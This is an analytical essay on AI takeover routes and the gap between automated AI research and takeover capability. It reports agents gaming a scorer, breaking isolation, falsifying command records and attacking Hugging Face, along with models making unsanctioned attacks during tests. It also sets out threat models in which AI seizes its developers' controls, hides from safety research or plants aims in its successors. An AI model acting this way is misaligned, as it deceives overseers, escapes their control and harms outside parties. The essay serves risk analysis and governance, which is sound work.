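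Some tasks might remain too difficult or too rare for robots. Binder thinks this would matter little for growth. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from all the others could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But the remaining tasks may be scattered. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a person nearby for the 1% of work its robots can't do, where a worker in another country couldn't help.

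Even if a few unautomated tasks barely slowed growth, they would prevent self-sufficiency. If AI production needed the equivalent of ten million workers and robots did 99% of the work, it would still need 100,000 people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map all of AI production and track how many people it needs. Lee would watch the output, cost and repairability of humanoids in particular. He expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that AI still needed people. Counting robots would not reveal another path to self-sufficiency that Cotra sees, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

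## What a takeover would require, and how near present systems are

AI systems could take over while still needing thousands of people to run their chip factories, as long as those people kept working. When takeover becomes possible therefore depends on how AI would gain power. It might seize computer systems, win human allies, turn automated armies against the people who built them, or quietly shape the AI systems its developer builds next. An attempt would probably combine these routes, but each needs different abilities, and automated research helps with some far more than with others.

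| Route | Abilities it needs most | Robots | What automated AI research adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing computer systems | Hacking and staying unnoticed | Not at first | Skill at programming, and access to the developer's own machines |
| Human allies | Bargaining and persuasion | No, while people do the physical work | New technology to offer, but little practice at politics |
| Automated armies | Coordination among the AI systems that control the weapons | Yes, in large numbers | Better robots and controllers, but no factories and no command |
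| Shaping successors | AI research and concealment | No | Both the ability and the access |

### Why hacking may come first

Carl Shulman emphasizes hacking most. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he points out that developers would punish an AI system in training for shooting at people or seizing territory. If AI systems did such things, the developers' controls would already have failed. Those controls are programs, including the ones that train a model, inspect it and limit what it can do online. AI that had taken over the computers it ran on could change them all, and people might keep receiving reports that all was well. Shulman thinks humanity could lose at this point, well before any visible struggle, without knowing it.

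Shulman also expects AI to start with plenty of intelligence but very little equipment. It would therefore do best at first with actions that depend on knowledge, for the same reason that a better algorithm brings benefits sooner than a better chip. Hacking is one such action, because it works on machines that already exist. It can also bring in money, as it does for the North Korean government. But Shulman says that stealing tens of billions of dollars wouldn't pay for a national military, and people could still physically destroy the servers. Hacking could remove the controls on AI, but AI would need something else to stay in power.

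AI might not have to escape to take over. Very large data centres are few and easy to find, so AI that secretly controlled one might do better to stay there, where people would keep supplying it with chips and electricity.

### Allies and armies

Shulman compared AI recruiting human allies to the Spanish doing so when they conquered the Aztec empire. Most of the soldiers who overthrew it were local people who had joined a small Spanish force with better weapons, and the Spanish later subjugated them too. AI might offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for factories and data centres. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that governments might accept because they feared a rival would, and that AI could combine its offers with threats.

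This route is risky for an AI because it has to reveal itself. If each official it approached had a 20% chance of exposing it, it would have about an 11% chance of approaching ten without being exposed. The AI could lower the risk by posing as a human group, or by making a few allies so strong that it needed no others.

An AI could also try to persuade people to act wildly against their own interests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt says it isn't clear that this is ever possible, but that if it were, takeover would be much easier. Shulman calls persuasion one tool among several and says people resist it a good deal.

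A takeover by an automated army would require less intelligent AI but more physical machinery. Greenblatt describes a "sudden robot coup", in which rival countries build robot armies to defend themselves against each other and the armies then seize power. He doesn't think the AI systems would have to be very superhuman. The AIs could strike while the robots still looked weaker than the human army, if they used cyberattacks to disrupt the response.

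Somebody would first have to build the robots and put AI in command of them. Shulman expects countries to do this because they distrust one another. A country with a lead of a year or two could wait, but in a close race each side might decide that waiting was too risky. The AI systems would also have to act together. Shulman notes that rival AI factions could ruin one another, as hostile countries can.

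### Shaping successors from inside a developer

Automated research gives AI systems much of what they would need to influence their successors, because systems that write the training code and run the experiments have the skill and access to change the next model's goals. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of successors in this way. Greenblatt adds that staff might not know what a large share of their own computers were doing, because so much would be happening so quickly.

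In the version of takeover that Greenblatt considers perhaps the most plausible, the AI systems then do nothing aggressive for a long time. They make sure that safety research doesn't expose them, and they cure diseases and build up industry. People are delighted and keep handing over more control, until AI runs the armies and nobody could take it back. The AI systems would need patience and consistent aims, but a much smaller advantage over people than an early attack would require, and people would build the robots for them.

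On this route, the point at which AI automates research is hard to separate from the point at which it could take over. AI might take the decisive step inside a laboratory around the time it automated research, but gain the power to overrule governments only years later. If nobody could discover and undo that first step, people could not use those years to prevent the takeover.

However, Greenblatt thinks AI systems could act early if they expected people to replace them with models that had other goals, or if they saw safeguards improving faster than their own abilities. An early attempt would be more likely to fail visibly, giving people a warning they wouldn't get from a system that waited.

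### Taking over before chip production expands

An AI would not need new factories to shape its successors, but the successors would still have to become capable enough to take over. The safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a leading developer could build AI capable of takeover before using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above the existing trend. Greenblatt puts the chance that this is feasible at about 75%, assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, and the chance that it would happen at about 60%. These estimates are for building AI capable of takeover, not for a takeover occurring.

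A tenfold expansion would take years and be hard to miss. A developer that needed it would depend on other organisations, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which would give both ASML and the Dutch government some say over what happened. If AI can become capable of a takeover before such an expansion, the world may never get that public and fairly slow period.

Greenblatt gives only about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could produce runaway growth. Even if runaway growth always led to takeover capability, the other 25 percentage points of his 75% estimate would have to come from the half of cases without it. His estimate therefore implies at least an even chance of reaching takeover capability in those cases. A single speedup in research from automation might be enough, or a developer might buy more of the chips that factories already make. When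 Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Switching the rest to AI chips would have multiplied the supply almost sevenfold without a new factory, though the possible increase shrinks as AI's share of production grows.

A critic commenting on the post replied that AI has always progressed by expanding chips, algorithms and spending together, and that nothing makes the level needed for a takeover an exception. The doubt is reasonable because Greenblatt's case for the software loop, like every other estimate, depends on poorly measured returns to research. Greenblatt also said he might well change the numbers on reflection.

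The definition of takeover capability matters as much as the returns. Greenblatt and Mallen count AI as capable of takeover if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding, alone or with human partners, while nobody else had powerful AI. Another participant pointed out that present systems might already qualify, since a country certain that it alone had advanced AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was awkward. A later definition in the same discussion depends on whether plausible action by human institutions within a few months could still prevent a takeover. This is closer to irreversible disempowerment, and present systems seem well short of it.

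### Hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used simulated company networks to measure AI models' progress in hacking. One simulation takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

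A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and a trend for shorter tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change. It had only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the two models passed nearly all of them.

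The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, as Mythos Preview did at first. With ten attempts and no defenders, it would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. If each failure had a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut it out for good, it would succeed only about 46% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

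OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

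Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, is a little more cautious. It concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which an attacker needs to stay unnoticed, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Evasion may matter more for a takeover than breaking in, because AI would have to keep control while skilled people looked for it.

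### Copying itself

A system that can copy itself onto new computers would be harder to shut down. AISI tests the parts of this ability separately with RepliBench, a set of tasks that uses simulated services such as cloud providers and payment companies. AISI argues that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate by itself, but doesn't claim that a model that can do every part could combine them.

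Tests of self-replication have become less reassuring as models' scores have risen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks simplified self-replication among other skills, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the increases as fast. The law firm CMS's summary of the same results, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), reports that AISI had found no evidence that models tried to replicate without prompting.

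Even complete success at copying itself would leave an AI far short of self-sufficiency, because copies on rented computers depend on people to run the power stations and on somebody to pay the bills. But a system that was shaping its successors, or waiting for people to build an army, might need only a few copies that nobody could find.

### Persuading people

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations involving about 6,900 people. The experiments compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The human experts could choose their topics, prepare in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. AI was reliably more persuasive, and it was more than three times as effective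 as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers held AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching, which suggests that AI was not using an irresistible technique. Outside an experiment, nobody would impose those limits on AI, but human persuaders would still have them.

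Giving money to a well-known charity is a much smaller step than betraying a government. The conversations were in text, and the participants had no rival adviser warning them about the other side. To gain allies, an AI system would have to win over a few powerful people and keep them loyal for months while others argued against it, which the study did not test. The study is better evidence about elections and public campaigns, where persuading a small share of a very large audience can be enough.

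### The Hugging Face incident

The abilities in these tests matter more if many AI systems can use them together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test when a group of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

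It began with a mistake in the test, which included some impossible tasks. Agents that couldn't solve them started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Most of their later work went into fooling that scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

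Some of the agents' behavior resembles what a takeover would require. They divided the work into large projects and agreed on rules for managing it. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Greenblatt had earlier argued that AI systems might be able to run a large conspiracy much more easily than people can, since they wouldn't need to recruit untrustworthy humans. The incident is evidence for this, although the agents were conspiring to pass a test.

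The agents also worked on altering the records of their own activity. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they saw were small. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and made little effort to hide from people, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct so much.

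The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material, about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure by the agents under investigation, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

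Breaking into a company also falls far short of keeping control of one. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Nobody has shown that they planned to survive the test or wanted power for its own sake. But they were willing to break rules and harm an outside company to get a good score, which is worrying because a more capable system might find that seizing computers or misleading people also helps it score well.

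Cotra, giving her own view after the investigation, thought that in ambition, cooperation and deception the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She expected that within another six months, leading agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. She thought a takeover might follow later, as hidden agents drew in more capable models and people handed the company's work over to them. Her forecast is therefore mainly about agents shaping their successors. It assumes that agents would turn their skill at deceiving a scorer against people, and the July evidence doesn't show whether they would.

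### Ability and willingness

Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere on a smaller scale. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testing organisations had found models trying to compromise other people's systems, sometimes successfully. One of them, AISI, found 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol across 122 attempts at two hacking tasks. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes these actions as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. It is uncertain how far the models recognised that they were dealing with real people.

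OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour, and in other tests it was better at staying within its authority. But AISI found that in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

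These findings don't necessarily conflict. The simulations covered different kinds of work, and a more capable model can do more harm even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose an older model tries an unauthorised attack in 40% of tests and completes 10% of its attempts, so that 4% of tests end in a completed attack. If a newer model tries half as often but completes 80% of its attempts, the share rises to 16%. Testers would learn more by reporting separately how often models try and how often they succeed.

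Developers' risk ratings combine these factors in different ways. OpenAI's Critical rating covers Astra's capabilities, not its aims. When METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, it was judging the chance of an actual disaster, which also depends on the models' aims and on safeguards. A model could therefore be correctly rated very high for hacking and low for catastrophic risk. The low rating would then rest increasingly on evidence about the model's aims, which is harder to collect than evidence about its skills.

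OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove that Astra is reliable everywhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is in a test. The company also found that Astra's written reasoning was a less dependable guide than Sol's to what the model was doing. OpenAI says this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does.

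### Which abilities are arriving first

AI's hacking ability has advanced further than its ability to automate research. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating in the same month that it described its research systems as interns, whose work people still direct. Both abilities draw on programming and have improved at a similar pace. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. But AI can practise hacking more easily, because a hacking attempt usually has a clear result, while choosing a good research question doesn't.

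AI systems have also become more persuasive than human experts in short written conversations before matching human researchers. The July incident suggests that large groups of agents can also coordinate before that point. These findings count against the simple view that AI will master research first and acquire dangerous skills afterwards. They give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the abilities needed for hard research are themselves dangerous, though the systems with these skills still can't make the most important research contributions alone.

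Chan and colleagues point out that AI might become superhuman in a narrow field such as hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so attack and defence could both speed up. That is more reassuring for banks and power grids than for AI developers, because a developer's AI agents already work inside its systems and need less skill at breaking in as they do more of its research.

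Other parts of a takeover still seem further off. Nobody has shown that AI can keep secret control of a defended network for months, hold the loyalty of powerful people, or pass its aims through several generations of models unnoticed. Robot armies that AI could take over do not exist at anything near the necessary scale. No route to takeover is possible until its hardest requirement is met, so a coup by automated armies would probably come well after automated research, unless people hurried to build those armies.

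The route through successors could open at about the same time as research automation. Greenblatt supposes that when AI first automates a whole company, its chance of seizing power might not be very high, because it would have few ways to do so. He expects the chance to rise as the systems improve, unless safeguards improve faster. By then the AI systems could be better hackers than their overseers and be writing the code that trains their successors, while people still ran every power station the systems depended on.

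## How long the gap would last and what people could do in it

If AI could take over by shaping its successors, the gap might end almost as soon as it began. For slower routes, the gap's length is the number of years AI would still need after research parity at today's pace of progress, divided by how much faster progress would be.

| Progress still needed, at today's pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
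|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 years | 2 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3 years 4 months | 1 year |

Most of the disputes are about either how much AI would speed up research or how much more progress a takeover would need. Erdil doubts that extra researchers would speed things up much without more chips, while Yudkowsky thinks a sudden jump could make most of the remaining progress at once. Even if two people agree that research would go ten times as fast, one could expect a gap of five weeks and the other a gap of a year, because nobody has measured how much progress a takeover would need.

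The table also holds only if the speed-up stays constant. In Chan and colleagues' central case, software progress starts at today's pace and becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. Four years' worth of progress at today's pace would then take about 18 months, but the first two years' worth would take more than 14 months and the last two only about three and a half. AI systems would be most useful for safety research in those last few months, when they would also be closest to being able to take over.

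### When the gap might begin

Clark sees at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Writing in May 2026, he expected a demonstration with a less advanced model within a year or two. Leading models may be harder, he says, because they cost far more and depend on the work of many people. In one test he cites, AI agents further trained small open models. The models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28% on average, compared with 51% for versions trained by the developers' own staff.

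Clark's milestone is closer to adequacy than to parity. An AI system that needed three years to build a slightly better successor would meet his description without speeding up progress. Chan and colleagues mention a different milestone, AI that can complete months-long research projects, which some tentative extrapolations put at mid-2028. Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If horizons double every four months, they will reach about ten months of full-time work by mid-2028, but only at a 50% success rate and on the kinds of task METR uses.

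Thomas Kwa gives a later date in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026. His median for automating 99% of AI research and development is mid to late 2032. In his model, AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, and people divide their time among the rest. Each remaining task therefore gets twice as much human labour when AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as much when it does 99%.

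Kwa assumes that extra labour has steeply diminishing returns. Under his range of assumptions, a hundredfold rise in labour with the same chips would multiply research output by between 1.6 and 5. Growth in compute adds more than growth in labour in his forecasts.

A laboratory that had automated 99% of its tasks in Kwa's sense might not have reached adequacy. People would still do the last 1%, and research would stop if they left, because no amount of other work could replace theirs. Kwa doesn't try to forecast how fast AI would improve after that point. He built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on its exact dates, but he thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

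Kwa's model simplifies one from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The original has 33 parameters instead of eight and continues to superintelligence, which arrives by about mid-2031 in its faster forecasts. Kwa found the original extremely sensitive to the parameter that determines whether time horizons grow ever faster. Changing it alone could move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

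In an August 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*), Greenblatt says he expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. His median for AI that can do any job better than any human, including jobs in politics, is around 2033. But he also says that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect the later milestone within a year.

These estimates are consistent. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In one, AI automates research in 2028 and surpasses people at every job in 2033. In another, the dates are 2031 and 2032, and in the last, 2034 and 2035. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, which are two years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three futures. Subtracting one median forecast from another can therefore make the gap look longer than the forecaster thinks it will probably be.

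Greenblatt expects four or five years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. At that speed, a gap of four years of progress would last 10 to 12 months. He acknowledges that this would require much faster algorithmic progress. He estimates that developers could now use the compute that trained GPT-3 in 2020 to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which was the best available about three years ago. This means six years of better algorithms and data have produced about three years of overall progress, with more compute supplying the rest. He thinks five years of overall progress without a large increase in compute would take roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, though the same two-to-one ratio would put it closer to ten.

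Patel found a speed-up of this size plausible by the end of the conversation, but he and Greenblatt still disagreed about whether AI trained on tasks with checkable answers could then run Google or persuade a president. Greenblatt expects such AI to learn a job quickly once it starts. He says current models can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. If this ability doesn't carry over to less checkable work, the gap would be longer for any takeover that depended on politics, because AI would need more progress after automating research.

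### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

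Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described similar paths, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes on pieces of research and eventually runs whole projects. Researchers at leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs could remove. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

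One researcher with company experience explained this split by saying that people at the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said that companies attract believers and have reason to exaggerate to investors. Another explanation was that academics risk ridicule if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so the interviews contain fewer than 25 independent judgements.

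The sample wasn't random, and only about one in seven people invited took part. One author devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions into some of them. The interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each opinion.

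Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which could hide the start of the gap from everyone else. The number is 17 of 25 in the paper's abstract, but half of the 20 who gave a clear answer in the detailed results. Twelve participants mentioned the danger of helping competitors, and ten mentioned that serving customers takes compute a company could use for its own research. But ten pointed out that companies get the revenue and investment they need by releasing products.

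### Using AI to make AI safer

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes what people might do in the gap, which she calls "crunch time". AI systems that could do AI research would shift much of their time from making better AI to protecting people. They would work on alignment, repair software flaws before attackers found them, speed up defences against new diseases and help people reach political agreements. Each generation of AI would help to make the next one safe. Cotra says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some form of this in their public safety plans.

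Her plan needs a period in which AI can transform safety research but people can still control it. She thinks this period would have to last at least six months to a year, and people would have to notice it approaching. If AI needed four more years of progress to become capable of takeover, a threefold speed-up would leave enough time, but a tenfold one would leave slightly too little.

The plan could also fail if AI were excellent at AI research but poor at everything else. Cotra imagines such systems reaching dangerous general intelligence almost by blind search, without having helped with safety before then. She thinks this problem is smaller for technical safety research, much of which resembles ordinary AI research. People could also direct AI researchers to improve AI's skills in other fields. But AI might be little help with slow physical work, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective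 equipment, so people would have to start that beforehand.

People would also have to trust what the AI systems produced. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that misaligned AI would be a particular problem for alignment research. Cotra thinks it would be just as much of a problem in other research. An AI system that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon, for example, would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence.

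Small alignment failures could build up as each generation of AI builds the next. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Some defensive work is easier to check than alignment. Engineers can test whether a repair closes a software flaw, but they have no comparable test of whether a new training method will keep a much more capable system honest.

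Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies wouldn't carry it out. A company with AI systems equivalent to 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because it would be under pressure to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic devoted a much larger share to safety in July, about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research, but Cotra says the companies' plans don't commit them to any particular share.

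If progress rises with the square root of research labour, a company that moved half of its AI researchers to safety work would slow its work on capabilities by only 29%. This would lengthen a gap of just under five months to just under seven. A company with 100,000 AI researchers would get about 28,000 researcher-years of safety work in that time, compared with 40 if it had assigned only 100 of them.

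But a rival could use the same months to overtake the more cautious company. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when AI starts to automate research. If a rival is a month behind but keeps all its AI systems working on capabilities, it would build AI capable of takeover in just under six months, about a month before the more cautious company.

Companies could avoid this by all moving the same share of their AI labour, but Cotra warns that such an agreement might break competition law. A government could require it instead, but officials would then have to decide what counts as safety research and send inspectors who understood the work well enough to check it. Cotra doubts that regulators have enough people with those skills.

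Funders outside the companies could also buy AI labour for safety work, if the companies would sell it. Cotra expects them to sell it at first, because competition is close and they need the money. Later, a company that had pulled ahead might keep its best models to itself or charge far more for access. She suggests that a foundation could prepare by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them, so that its funds would grow as the price of compute rose.

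Cotra would like to combine this plan with slowing down. If AI would otherwise go from automating research to vast superiority over people in a year, she would like that to take ten years or more. She would prefer many small steps to a ten-year pause, because progress might jump when the pause ended. AI systems could do protective work throughout the slower transition.

### How people would know it had begun

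A company's safety thresholds might show that the gap was near. Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of pace, though METR's central estimate is just below it. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September was a company goal, and reaching it would not require OpenAI to slow down.

Even if Anthropic has crossed this threshold, the gap may not have begun, because a doubled pace can still be well short of research parity. Evidence of a speedup also arrives late, because at double speed a year's worth of progress happens during six months of measurement. A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the more concretely any such limit is defined, the less closely it matches the actual danger.

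Cotra would watch how much authority companies give to AI. One sign is the share of code changes that are both written and reviewed mostly by AI, since progress can't become extremely fast while people have to approve everything. She also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a model, and to report cases in which AI lied about something important and hid the evidence.

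Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, propose that governments consider requiring companies to report much of this. Some figures, such as how a company divides its research spending, would help predict an intelligence explosion. Others, including AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms are improving, would help show whether one had started. Companies would also report how they oversee their internal systems, when AI influences major research decisions, and what goes wrong.

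These reports would go to governments and outside auditors, and Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside some companies. Cotra would rather make the most important information public. She doubts that a small government team could interpret it fast enough or persuade everyone else to act. If the data were public, a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan could examine it and perhaps change his mind. Companies have more reason to resist publication, because the figures could reveal their progress to competitors or embarrass them. Even industry-wide totals might not protect them, because with so few leading companies, people might guess each one's figures.

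### Whether developers stop

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused for two weeks the training aimed at deploying its latest models, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

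OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses in which they had access to tools. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training, saying it would first have to be confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

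These decisions are evidence that companies can pause despite competition. But the companies stopped after something had visibly gone wrong, and AI systems that behaved well while waiting for a better opportunity would give no such warning. The pauses with known lengths were also short. Two more weeks would lengthen a five-month gap by only about 10%, whereas Cotra wants to make a one-year transition at least ten times as long.

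Companies may be less willing to stop when a rival is close. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together at the start of crunch time, so this exception would apply then.

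### Rules that could make a slowdown last

Governments could apply the same rule to every company, so that none would fall behind by stopping. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. One warned that setting a limit too early could block useful work and setting it too late would make it useless. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, which would help people decide when to act but wouldn't slow a company by itself.

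Chan and colleagues suggest ways to control the pace more directly. Governments could let only companies with adequate safety measures continue, or limit how much AI's capabilities could increase in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare to halt particular automated research projects without shutting down everything else. Countries could develop ways to verify one another's compliance before they needed an agreement. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

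These measures would have to be ready before the gap began. If a government needed 18 months to pass a law and set up an inspectorate, a gap of 16 months would end before the inspectors started work. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and put them into effect as evidence emerges.

Defences outside AI would need the same head start. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine.
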